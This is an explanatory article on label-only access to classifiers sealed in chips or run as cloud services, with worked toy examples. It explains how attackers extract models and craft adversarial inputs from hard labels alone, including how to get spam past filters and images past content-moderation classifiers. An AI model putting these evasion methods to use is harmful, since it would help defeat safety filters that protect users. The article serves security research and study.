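# Hard-label access to classifiers in chips and cloud services, and what attackers can learn from it

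## What does a hard-label classifier tell the person who queries it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter has two classes, and an image classifier may have a thousand. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are fixed during training. Companies seal such networks inside chips or run them on their own servers, and users often see only the name of the chosen class, called the hard label. Someone who can only submit inputs and see their hard labels has label-only access. A query is one input together with its answer.

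A classifier that returns only labels reveals close to the least information a working classifier can, so label-only access is a natural test of how well a model can be kept secret. An attacker may use the labels to fool the model or copy it, and an investigator may use them to work out whose model a product contains.

### From a photograph to a label

A network that sorts photographs into wolf, husky and cat receives each photograph as a long list of pixel brightnesses. It multiplies and adds these numbers through its layers and ends with one raw score for each class, called a logit. For one photograph, the logits might be 4.1 for wolf, 3.9 for husky and −1.0 for cat (these numbers and those in the examples below are invented).

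Logits can be negative and have no natural scale, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the three results. Here the powers are 60.3, 49.4 and 0.4, which gives 54.8% for wolf, 44.9% for husky and 0.3% for cat. A last step, argmax, keeps only the class with the largest value, so the user sees "wolf" and none of the probabilities.

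The user can't tell from the label "wolf" that the network nearly output "husky" for the first photograph. A second photograph, with logits of 9, 1 and 0, gets a wolf probability above 99.9%, and the user sees the same label.

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) sort attackers by how much of this chain they can see. Attackers with full access see the network's structure and parameters, those with score access see the outputs of the last layer (logits, probabilities or confidences), and those with label-only access see only the argmax. If attackers with full access brighten a single pixel, they can calculate the effect on every logit without sending a query. With score access, they might see the wolf probability fall from 54.8% to 54.7%, and so learn which way to change the image next. With label-only access, they would see the label "wolf" both before and after the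 change.

### What labels leave open

Softmax discards some information before the argmax. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every power of e by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the sum. So nobody can recover the original logits from the probabilities alone, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. The probabilities still preserve the differences between logits: the natural logarithm of 54.8/44.9 is about 0.2, which is 4.1 minus 3.9.

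The argmax also hides differences in confidence. Mattei and Loureiro study multiplying all logits by one positive number, which engineers do to correct overconfident classifiers. This changes the probabilities but not the hard predictions, so an owner could adjust a model's confidence this way without label-only users noticing.

| Logits (wolf, husky, cat) | Probabilities | Hard label |
|---|---|---|
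| 4.1, 3.9, −1.0 | 54.8%, 44.9%, 0.3% | wolf |
| 9.1, 8.9, 4.0 (5 added to each) | 54.8%, 44.9%, 0.3% | wolf |
| 8.2, 7.8, −2.0 (each doubled) | 59.9%, 40.1%, 0.002% | wolf |
| 9.0, 1.0, 0.0 (a different photograph) | 99.95%, 0.03%, 0.01% | wolf |

Hard labels do not fully determine a classifier's logits, even if someone queries every possible input. Let z_c(x) be the logit of class c on input x, and replace it with a·z_c(x) + g(x), where a is any positive number and g is any function of the input that is the same for every class. This multiplies the gap between any two classes, z_c(x) − z_d(x), by a. The sign of the gap does not change, so the classifier gives the same label as before on every input.

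Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) make this point in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* for the case where g is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. They therefore judge a copied model by how often its labels agree with the original's on a stated distribution of inputs, and separately measure how well the parameters match.

### The least number of queries

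A hard-label query to a classifier with K classes has at most K possible answers, so it yields at most log₂ K bits of information about the model, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. Ten logits stored as 32-bit numbers take up 320 bits, almost a hundred times as much. Both figures are upper limits, because an answer that the querier could have predicted carries no information.

A counting argument gives a lower limit on the queries needed to identify a hidden model. Suppose the model is one of N candidates, and any two candidates differ on at least one input. With K possible labels, each query splits the remaining candidates into at most K groups, and in the worst case the largest group remains. At least N/K^q candidates are then left after q queries, so identifying the model takes at least log N / log K queries. With a thousand candidates and ten labels, that is at least three queries.

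Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, gives the two-label version of this bound, which is log₂ N queries for N candidate functions. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, proved that a randomised method that succeeds at least three times in four can save no more than one query. They showed that one setting of the random choices works for at least half of the candidates, then applied the ordinary bound to that half.

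A neural network with a million 8-bit parameters has 8 million bits to recover. If every combination of parameter values produced a different pattern of labels, recovering them from a ten-class model would take at least 2.4 million queries if it returned only labels, compared with 25,000 if it returned all ten logits. The true minimum is lower because many combinations behave alike.

This is only a minimum, and an attacker may need far more queries. Much of the theory goes back to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which considers a program that learns by questioning a human expert. In a membership query, the program names an item and the expert answers whether it belongs to the unknown set. Angluin notes that this answer gives one bit. A cloud service with two labels answers the same kind of question.

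Suppose the unknown set contains a single string of n binary digits. Each "no" rules out only one string, so in the worst case a learner needs 2^n − 1 queries to find the one in the set. For n = 20, the counting bound is 20 queries, but the worst case is 1,048,575. A classifier altered to misbehave on one secret picture would pose much the same problem.

### Bisection to a boundary point

For the most part, a classifier divides the input space into regions, each assigned to a class. These regions meet along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Someone who queries the classifier can locate this boundary well from the labels alone.

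Someone with two inputs that the classifier labels differently, A and B, can find a point on the decision boundary by binary search. They first query the midpoint between the inputs. If its label is A, there is a boundary crossing in the half nearer the B input; if it has any other label, there is one in the half nearer the A input. They then repeat the search on that half. Each query halves the gap, so 20 queries shrink it by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and locate a boundary point to within the remaining gap. If the line between the inputs crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings. The service must also accept inputs precise enough to fall inside the remaining gap.

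A classifier for a two-pixel camera is a simple example. The pixels, x and y, each range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the classifier labels each image "dark" or "bright". It computes a logit of x + 2y for bright and a constant logit of 1.2 for dark, but the querier can't see either logit.

The classifier labels the corner (0, 0) dark and the corner (1, 1) bright. On the diagonal between them, it labels the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) bright, then (0.25, 0.25) and (0.375, 0.375) dark, and (0.4375, 0.4375) bright. These four queries show that the label changes between 0.375 and 0.4375 on the diagonal, and after 20 queries the estimate is within a millionth of (0.4, 0.4). A second search, from (0, 0) to the bright corner (0, 1), finds the change at (0, 0.6).

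If the querier knows that the boundary is straight, those two points determine it as the line x + 2y = 1.2. After 43 queries, including the three at the corners, the querier can predict the label of practically every picture the camera could take, and knows that the second pixel counts twice as much as the first. The querier still doesn't know the scale of the logits, because logits of 10x + 20y and 12 would have produced the same 43 labels.

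Being free to make up inputs can greatly reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, compare a learner who can query any point with one who must choose from a pool of ready-made examples. For straight-line classifiers in two dimensions, the number of queries needed to reduce the error to ε grows like log(1/ε) for the first learner and like 1/ε for the second.

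Their explanation uses points on a convex curve. A line can separate any one of these points from the rest, so a learner who can query only those points has to test them one by one. A learner who can also query points off the curve can find the line by a kind of bisection. This advantage depends on the shape of the classes. If the positive class is an interval that may shrink to a single point, even the freedom to query any point gives no such speed-up. Someone who can send arbitrary files to a service is like the learner who can query off the curve, while someone who can only show real objects to a camera is closer to the restricted learner.

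### Adversarial examples and the spam filter

A boundary near an ordinary input is also a weakness, because a slight change to the input can make the model give a wrong label. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In *SEA*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2023) write the condition as f(x′) ≠ f(x), where the changed input x′ is visually similar to the original x. They note that most attacks enforce this similarity by limiting the size of the change.

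In the two-pixel camera, the picture (0.3, 0.3) is labelled dark. Brightening only the first pixel flips the label after a change of 0.3. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it and meets it at (0.36, 0.42), a distance of 0.13. With real photographs, bisecting between a wolf and a cat usually produces an image that looks like a double exposure, and anyone who looked at it would see that it had been altered. A decision-based attack, which searches using only hard labels, therefore has to move from its first boundary point to one much closer to the original picture.

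*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives an early method for learning about a linear classifier from its labels. Such a classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and wants a passing message that differs as little as possible from the intended spam. For features that can take any value, the method first changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a non-zero weight. The attacker can set that weight to 1 or −1, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label.

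The attacker then bisects along that feature to find an input just on the passing side of the boundary, and moves it a known distance inside with one further step of size 1. Next, the attacker changes each of the other features in turn until the label flips. A feature that needs a change of 5 has about one fifth the weight of the first feature. Lowd and Meek proved that this recovers every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, for any chosen ε, and that the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the attacker wants to disguise an input while minimizing a weighted sum of the changes, altering one feature is enough: the one whose weight in the classifier is largest relative to its weight in that sum.

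Words in an email are harder to probe than numerical features, because a word is either present or absent and there is no midpoint to query. Deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of word changes, without learning all the weights.

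They tested this in simulation on two filters they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median attack took about 10,000 queries against one filter and 25,000 against the other. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the medians rose to 119,000 and 261,000. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack failed because swapping words in the message body never exposed a useful feature. In the other runs, the typical disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one, and the worst needed 50% more. A patient spammer with a test account could have made the smaller numbers of queries, but they would have been conspicuous.

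Neural networks seldom have straight boundaries, so the method for recovering weights does not work on them unmodified. The evasion method depends less on straight boundaries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends it to any two-label classifier with one convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The number of queries is again polynomial, and the attacker finds a near-minimal change that evades the classifier without reconstructing the boundary.

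## When do chips and cloud services return only a label?

Whether users see scores or only a label depends on the design of the system's last step. Chip designers often have reason to omit the scores, because computing probabilities takes time and circuitry and doesn't change which class is chosen. Cloud providers gain little by omitting them, since a few extra numbers add little data to a reply, and many providers return them. People who use cloud classifiers indirectly, through a website or an app, are more likely to see only a decision.

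### Why a chip can do without softmax

Engineers who need very fast answers or have little power to spare sometimes build a neural network directly into a chip's circuits. They can use an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), whose circuits they can reconfigure after manufacture, or an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), whose circuits are permanent. Designing either by hand is slow. *hls4ml* (Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that translates a trained network into a circuit design for either kind of chip. The tool's uses include particle physics experiments at CERN, network firewalls, self-driving cars and heart monitoring.

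Softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities, never changes which class has the highest score, because e^x grows with x and every class has the same divisor. A circuit that outputs only the top class can therefore skip softmax and compare the logits, which takes K − 1 comparisons for K classes.

Softmax needs K exponentials, a sum and a division, which are awkward to compute on a chip. Chips often use small fixed-size numbers, which exponentials can overflow (e^20 is about 485 million). Designers usually avoid this by subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The circuit must find the largest logit to do this, so it has in effect picked the winning class before it computes any exponentials.

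Chips built with hls4ml look up softmax's exponentials in a table of stored values. Schulte and colleagues found that such tables use few of a chip's resources, so dropping softmax may save little space, and the time it saves may matter more.

The tables also limit how much the probabilities can reveal. *Layer attributes*, Fast Machine Learning's reference for hls4ml's settings, gives the default softmax table 18-bit numbers, with 8 bits for the whole-number part. The other 10 bits give steps of 1/1024, or about 0.1%. For the photograph with logits of 9, 1 and 0, subtracting the largest logit leaves 0, −8 and −9. Since e^−8 (about 0.0003) and e^−9 (about 0.0001) round to zero, the chip would report 100% for wolf and 0% for everything else. An attacker learns almost nothing beyond the label when the network is this confident.

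### The last stage in hls4ml and FINN

hls4ml gained its label-only option in October 2022. bo3z (2022), in *Argmax Softmax*, a proposed change to the tool's code, argued that softmax never alters the winning class and that a classifier can therefore skip it. A reviewer noticed that the first version, although its name was "argmax", simply passed the logits through. The final version has two separate settings:

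- "Argmax" returns a list with a 1 for the winning class and a 0 for every other class, so wolf becomes 1, 0, 0. This carries the same information as the label. Fast Machine Learning describes it as a way to save resources and clock cycles when only the top class matters.
- "Skip" removes softmax and returns the raw logits.

The Argmax and Skip settings both remove softmax, but Argmax returns only the label, while Skip reveals everything the probabilities would, plus the common offset that softmax cancels. Someone who knows only that a chip has no softmax can't tell which kind of access it gives.

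The other tool, FINN, is an experimental framework from AMD's research group for running quantized networks on FPGAs. The parameters of these networks have only a few bits each. FINN uses a library called QONNX, which can add a "top-k" stage to the end of a network. This stage outputs the positions in the class list of the k highest-scoring classes, instead of the scores. By default k is 5, so an engineer who wants a hard label has to set it to 1.

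With ten classes, five ranked labels can form 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 different answers, or up to 14.9 bits per query, compared with 3.3 bits for one label. A ranking also shows when the third-placed class overtakes the second, even if the top class stays the same.

When only the positions matter, FINN can simplify the arithmetic that comes before them. If a network multiplies all its scores by 0.05 and then adds 2, the chip can leave out both operations. According to FINN's *Transformation*, this changes the output values but not the indices. The multiplier has to be positive, because a negative one would reverse the order. Different logits can produce the same hard label, so FINN can save circuitry this way, and the finished chip may never compute the original model's logits.

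FINN's *Custom Op* includes a hardware layer named LabelSelect, and measurements from two of the framework's tutorial networks fit a design that outputs only a label. Daiphys' *FINN*, a user's notes on running these networks on a small development board, reports how much data moved in and out. A network that recognises handwritten digits processed 776,292 images per second, reading 608.6 megabytes per second and writing 0.776. For each image, it therefore read 784 bytes, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 picture, and wrote one byte, which can identify one of ten digits but not hold ten scores. The second network, which classifies small colour photographs, read 3,072 bytes per image and also wrote one.

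Developers also run argmax on commercial chips. In *Argmax 16bit output*, a post on the chip maker Hailo's user forum, Luca_Gessi described a network that picks the largest of 5,000 values on a Hailo-8 chip. It crashed because the output had only 8 bits, which can distinguish 256 classes, while 5,000 classes need 13 bits. This single report doesn't show how common such designs are.

### Why designers keep the scores

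A designer who keeps hls4ml's default softmax setting builds a chip that returns scores, not only a label. bo3z kept softmax as the default because users sometimes want the probabilities.

Chip makers also meet this demand. AMD's *Softmax* (2022), part of the guide to a neural network processor for its FPGA-based chips, describes a separate hardware block that computes softmax and returns floating-point numbers for up to 1,023 classes. AMD says the block is up to 160 times faster in some applications than software on the chip's ordinary processor. Intel's *Module*, a page from the manual for its FPGA tools, also lists softmax as an optional block.

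When softmax runs in software, the neural network circuits pass their raw outputs to a processor, which may then pick the label. The user of the finished product sees only a label, while scores still travel between parts inside it. (What an attacker can measure there is a matter for the section on holding the chip.)

A common reason to keep scores is to apply a cut-off. Suppose a wildlife camera reports "wolf" only when the probability is at least 57%, and otherwise reports "unsure". The first photograph, at 54.8%, gets "unsure". If the owner doubles all the logits, the probability rises to 59.9% and the answer becomes "wolf". Someone who sees only the answers can now detect a change in confidence that a plain argmax would have hidden.

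With two classes, a designer can apply a probability cut-off without softmax. A probability of at least 80% is the same as a logit lead of at least ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, so the circuit only has to subtract one logit from the other and compare the result with that threshold. With three or more classes, the probability depends on all the logits, so the lead over the runner-up is not enough to determine it. For the person querying the camera, "unsure" is another label, and bisection finds its decision boundary in the same way as any other.

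### What cloud services return

As of 2025, the large general-purpose image services returned scores with their labels. Amazon's Rekognition gave each label a confidence score from 0 to 100 and left out labels below 55 unless the customer chose another limit. Google's Cloud Vision also gave a score with each label. An attacker with an account on either service therefore did not need the slower methods that work from labels alone.

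Content moderation services, which check images for material such as nudity or violence, varied more:

- Rekognition's moderation function returned a confidence for each category it detected.
- OpenAI's moderation interface returned a yes-or-no flag for each category, along with a score between 0 and 1.
- Google's SafeSearch rated each category on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
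- Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety gave images a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 in each category.

The last two come close to hard labels. Five possible ratings give at most 2.3 bits per category, and four give at most 2 bits. But because the ratings are ordered, an attacker trying to get a violent image past SafeSearch would see its rating drop from "very likely" to "likely" before it got through, progress that a plain "blocked" label would hide.

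So label-only access describes most of these interfaces poorly, but it fits the products that other companies build on them much better. A photo-sharing site might receive a violence score of 0.93, compare it with its own threshold, and tell the uploader only that it has refused the picture. The uploader then has label-only access to a model that gives the site scores. The uploader also learns less from a refusal than from a label returned directly by the classifier, because a second model or a human moderator may have made the decision.

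Some products naturally show only a decision. Face unlock either opens the phone or leaves it locked. Apple's Face ID asks for the passcode after five failed matches, so a stranger gets very few queries. Antivirus programs usually pass a file or name the threat, which amounts to a hard label with many classes. If the scanner runs entirely on the user's computer, the user can test as many altered files as they like.

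### One seller and many buyers

*Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, assumes that a seller supplies a classifier to several buyers. Each buyer gets a slightly different copy that does the same job, either sealed in an FPGA or ASIC or running on a cloud platform. Buyers can submit inputs but see only hard labels, and they don't know what data the seller used for training. The seller has full access to every copy.

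One buyer is malicious and wants to fool the others' copies, but can't query them. The buyer therefore looks for an adversarial example on their own copy and hopes it works on the rest. Fang and colleagues give the example of someone who uses their own self-driving car to work out how to deface a road sign, then defaces a real one to trick passing cars. The copies are made to differ so that an investigator who recovers the sign can trace it to the copy the attacker used.

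Sealing a model in a chip or cloud platform hides its parameters but does not by itself limit buyers to hard labels, though Fang and colleagues infer the limit from the sealing alone. The outputs depend on the model's last stage, and a seller who used hls4ml's default would give every buyer the probabilities. The seller has to choose label-only output deliberately, in the chip's design or in the code that answers cloud queries. That would be a reasonable choice, but it is still a scenario. Fang and colleagues trained their image classifiers on a graphics card and attacked them with software tools, and their experiments did not involve sealed chips.

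On a cloud platform, the seller could check the query logs for the thousands of near-identical pictures that a search for adversarial examples tends to produce. A buyer with a chip could run the same search at home, and an investigator would have little evidence except the defaced sign. Making each copy different is also harder in some hardware. Each FPGA can load its own configuration, but an ASIC with the whole model fixed in its circuits would need a separate design for every buyer. The seller could avoid this by keeping the added network in rewritable memory, since the copies share one main classifier and differ only in that small network.

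### How chips and cloud services compare

| | Model sealed in a chip | Model behind a cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the device | The customer | The provider |
| Who can log queries | Usually nobody but the customer, unless the product records and reports them | The provider, for every query |
| Rate limits and price | The speed of the chip; almost no cost per query after purchase | The provider's limits; usually a fee per image |
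| Control over the exact input | Full control for someone who can reach the chip's input; otherwise only through the product's camera or sensor | Control over the uploaded file, which the provider may resize or compress before classifying it |
| Physical leakage | Timing, power use and electromagnetic emission, measurable at close range | Mainly response time, with added noise from the network |
| Replacing the model | FPGA: a new configuration, if the product accepts updates. ASIC: new parameters if they are in writable memory, otherwise a new chip | The provider can switch models for all customers at once |

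The difference in speed can be very large. Going by the times Daiphys recorded, the chip ran the digit network on about 117,000 images per second, including the time to prepare and copy the data. The most demanding of Lowd and Meek's spam attacks took a median of 261,000 queries, which this chip could answer in a little over two seconds. The colour-photograph network, at about 1,900 images per second, would need just over two minutes. These rates are for batches of 1,000 images. A single bisection would run more slowly because each query depends on the previous answer, but an attacker could fill the batches by running many searches side by side.

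Cloud image services typically charged about $1 to $1.50 per thousand images in 2025, so the same 261,000 queries would have cost roughly $260 to $390. A determined attacker could afford that. The greater risk is that the provider notices the traffic and closes the account.

Even someone with direct access to a chip's input can't make arbitrarily small changes. The digit network accepts one byte per pixel, which allows 256 levels of brightness. If an attacker bisects between two images, the two closest images after eight halvings differ by at most one level in any pixel, and the search can't get much finer. The 20 halvings used on the two-pixel camera require far more precise inputs. Cloud services that accept 8-bit image files have the same limit.

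How easily an owner can replace a model in a chip depends on where the designer put the parameters. Schulte and colleagues describe one option in hls4ml that builds them into the multiplier circuits, which suits small, very fast networks, and another that keeps them in on-chip memory. FINN can also produce a parameter file to load while the chip is running. Being able to replace the model matters most after someone has found an adversarial example. A cloud provider can retrain the model and deploy the new version to everyone. If the parameters are part of an ASIC's circuits, the same altered input will keep working on every unit sold until the owners replace the hardware.

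## How can an attacker find inputs that fool the model using labels alone?

Most decision-based attacks start with a large change to the input that produces a wrong label, such as heavy random noise, then shrink the change while checking that the label stays wrong. Shrinking it takes most of the queries.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so a wolf may become a husky or a cat. A targeted attack needs one chosen label, such as "cat", and usually starts from a real picture of that class. Researchers measure the size of a change by straight-line distance or by maximum change. The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The maximum change is the largest change to any one value. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a straight-line distance of 10 means a typical change of 6 or 7 brightness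 levels out of 255 per value.

### Walking along the boundary

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first method of this kind to work on large neural networks and natural photographs. For an untargeted attack, the attacker generates random noise until the model mislabels it, then repeats three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original photograph the same, and query the result.
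2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.

The attacker also uses the results of the sideways steps to set their length. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over short distances, so about half of all small random steps from it keep the wrong label. If far fewer than half do, the boundary curves noticeably over that distance, and the attacker shortens the steps. The steps towards the original image also shrink as the altered image gets closer to it, and the attack ends when their length is close to zero.

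Brendel and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50, a model that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. The final changes were about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model, but each image took about 1.2 million queries. DeepFool, a full-access attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. (A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises or lowers a score fastest.) The 1.2 million queries were for running the attack until it stopped improving, and the images looked convincing much earlier. In one targeted run, after about 10,000 queries, people could see only a tiger cat in the picture, but the model still classified it as a Dalmatian.

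The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, a defence that makes a network's gradients almost vanish. A standard gradient attack failed completely against two small networks trained this way, but the Boundary Attack still found small changes that fooled them because it doesn't use gradients.

### Estimating a direction from plus and minus signs

The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, but a failure also says something about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses failures as well as successes. At a boundary point x, the attacker tries B random steps of the same small length δ, in directions u₁ to u_B. Let φ be +1 if the label after a step is wrong and −1 if it is the original label. The attacker then averages the signed directions:

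(1/B) × [φ(x + δu₁)·u₁ + … + φ(x + δu_B)·u_B]

If a step brings back the original label, the attacker reverses it before averaging, because the opposite step would probably have kept the wrong label. The parts of the steps that run along the boundary tend to cancel, so the average points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the wrong-label side.

The two-pixel camera shows how this works. It labels a picture bright when x + 2y is above 1.2, and the attacker wants a bright-labelled picture as close as possible to the dark picture (0.3, 0.3). Brightening the first pixel and bisecting gives the boundary point (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.3. From there the attacker tries six steps of length 0.01:

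| Direction tried | Picture queried | Label | Signed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.610, 0.300) | bright | (1, 0) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.594, 0.308) | bright | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.608, 0.294) | dark | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, −1) | (0.600, 0.290) | dark | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.606, 0.308) | bright | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.592, 0.294) | dark | (0.8, 0.6) |

The signed directions add up to (1.0, 3.8), and their average is (0.17, 0.63). The true perpendicular is (1, 2), so the direction estimated from six labels is only 12 degrees off. The attacker now jumps from the boundary point in the estimated direction. The first jump is 0.3 long, the current distance to the original, and lands at about (0.68, 0.59), which is bright. (If it had been dark, the attacker would have halved the jump until the label was bright.) Bisecting from there towards the original gives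 a new boundary point at about (0.42, 0.39). This point is 0.149 from the original, about half the previous distance, and the shortest possible distance is 0.134.

Photographs are much harder because they have many more directions. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the accuracy of such estimates. If the attacker tries q steps at right angles to each other in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages (1 + (2/π)(q − 1))/d. With 100 steps and 150,528 pixel values, the estimate is almost 89 degrees away from the true direction. The cosine is still about eight times as large as for a single random step, and many small gains add up. HopSkipJump uses 100 steps in the first round and more in later ones.

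The steps must also be tiny so that the boundary is nearly flat across them. HopSkipJump sets δ to the current distance divided by d. At a distance of 10 on a 224 × 224 photograph, a typical pixel value then changes by less than a ten-thousandth of one brightness level. A network running in a research program can process changes this small, but saving the image in an 8-bit file rounds them away, so an attacker limited to such files would need much longer steps.

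In 2019, HopSkipJump greatly improved on the Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs and measured the median straight-line distance between each original and its altered version. In untargeted attacks, the median after 1,000 queries was 9.75, compared with 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, it was 0.84, compared with 2.71. HopSkipJump's targeted attacks were much slower, with medians of 72 after 1,000 queries and 11 after 20,000.

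### Measuring distance along a ray

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, approached the problem differently. Their attack, OPT, picks a direction θ from the original input x₀ and measures how far the attacker must go before the label changes:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

Here f gives the model's label, y₀ is the original label and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. For a targeted attack, the condition is that the label equals the target. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g.

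From the camera's dark picture, g is 0.3 in direction (1, 0), 0.15 in direction (0, 1) and 0.134 in direction (1, 2). The label jumps from dark to bright, but g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so the attacker can keep adjusting the direction to make g smaller. The same approach works on models made of decision trees, which have no gradients even for someone with full access.

OPT finds the slope of g by measuring g, turning θ slightly and measuring again. It averages the result over 20 random turns. Each measurement uses bisection, which can take tens of queries. On ResNet-50, Cheng, Le and colleagues needed about 71,000 queries per image to reach an average distance of 7.0 in untargeted attacks, and 237,000 to reach 3.1.

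*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these queries. To tell whether a turn helps, the attacker only needs to know whether the new distance is shorter than the old one. One query can check this, by going the old distance in the new direction and looking at the label. In the camera, the old direction is (1, 0) and the old distance is 0.3. Going 0.3 in the direction (1, 0.1) leads to about (0.599, 0.330), which is bright, so the boundary is closer that way. Sign-OPT checks many random turns like this, often 200, and adds them up, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on the result. It measures g properly only when it moves.

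Cheng, Singh and colleagues reported that their attack, Sign-OPT, needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks. It was slightly slower at first than HopSkipJump, which also gets one sign per query, but ended with slightly smaller changes to the input.

### Flipping blocks of pixels

If the limit is on the maximum change to any one pixel value, the attacker may as well change every value by the full amount and only has to decide whether to raise or lower each one. For a flat boundary, an attack of this kind is the best possible. From (0.3, 0.3), raising both of the camera's pixels reaches the boundary after a change of 0.1 to each, while lowering the first and raising the second takes a change of 0.3 to each.

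RayS, from 2020, searches only these up-or-down directions. As Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the attacker starts by raising every value, then splits the list of values in two and reverses one half at a time, keeping a reversal only if it brings the boundary closer. The attacker then does the same with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. Neighbouring pixels often need to move the same way, so one early reversal can correct thousands of values at once. RayS doesn't estimate a gradient, but it uses bisection to compare distances to the boundary.

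*ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries for those comparisons. It reverses two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know the exact distance to the boundary in either direction. If both give a wrong label, the attacker tries a shorter distance. One version picks the median of the typical distribution of boundary distances, where a single test is most likely to show which direction is better.

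Liu and colleagues studied why reversing blocks works so well. For a small maximum change, the ideal direction moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, and they proved that RayS approaches this direction if it picks nearly the best block in each round. By their formula, an attacker who chose whole directions at random would need to try about 15 trillion to have an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, even on an image of only 32 × 32 pixels. But an attacker often needs to get only some of the signs right. In earlier experiments that they cite, getting the most important 20% to 30% right fooled the model more than 70% of the time.

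DPAttack starts with a better direction than RayS does, and it finds this direction without querying the model. It splits the photograph into small blocks and measures how much coarse and fine patterns vary between them. It then makes random noise with the same mix of patterns and uses the signs of that noise as its first direction. On ResNet-50, the maximum change to any value needed to reach the boundary had a median of 0.069 in this direction, compared with 0.533 in RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then reverses groups of values that share a sign in the noise, so it works with 6,000 to 20,000 groups instead of about 150,000 separate values.

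### Using the shape of the boundary

Some attacks use geometry instead of random trial steps around a boundary point. If the boundary is flat, the point on it closest to the original picture lies on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to a known boundary point. In the camera, the original is at (0.3, 0.3) and the known boundary point is at (0.6, 0.3), so the circle has centre (0.45, 0.3) and radius 0.15, and the closest boundary point is (0.36, 0.42). Along the upper arc from (0.6, 0.3) to the original, the label stays bright up to that closest point and then turns dark. The attacker can therefore find the point by bisecting the arc, without estimating a gradient.

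A photograph has too many dimensions for one circle to suffice, so the attacker has to repeat the search in different flat slices through the image space. Xu and colleagues describe two attacks, CGBA and SurFree. CGBA searches along such semicircles, while SurFree (2021) tries a series of directions chosen by geometry and estimates no gradient. GeoDA (2020) also uses geometry, relying on the boundary being nearly flat, but still estimates the perpendicular from labels. Ma, Guo and colleagues' *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) uses a tangent line to choose a move towards the nearest part of the boundary.

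Skipping the gradient helps most early in an attack. In untargeted tests by Xu and colleagues on the Inception-v4 classifier, SurFree's average distance after 2,000 queries was 38, better than HopSkipJump's 45. The two were level at 4,000 queries, and by 10,000 HopSkipJump was ahead, at 12 to SurFree's 14.

### Fewer dimensions and a second model

Since accuracy depends so heavily on the number of dimensions, attackers can try to search fewer of them. QEBA, from 2020, is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its random steps from a smaller set, such as smooth patterns without fine detail. Steps drawn from 56 × 56 colour images enlarged to full size, for example, have only 9,408 dimensions. By the formula above, 100 such steps would give an estimate four times better aligned than 100 steps drawn from all the dimensions of a 224 × 224 photograph, provided the useful direction is smooth. The attacker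 can't find any part of that direction that depends on fine detail.

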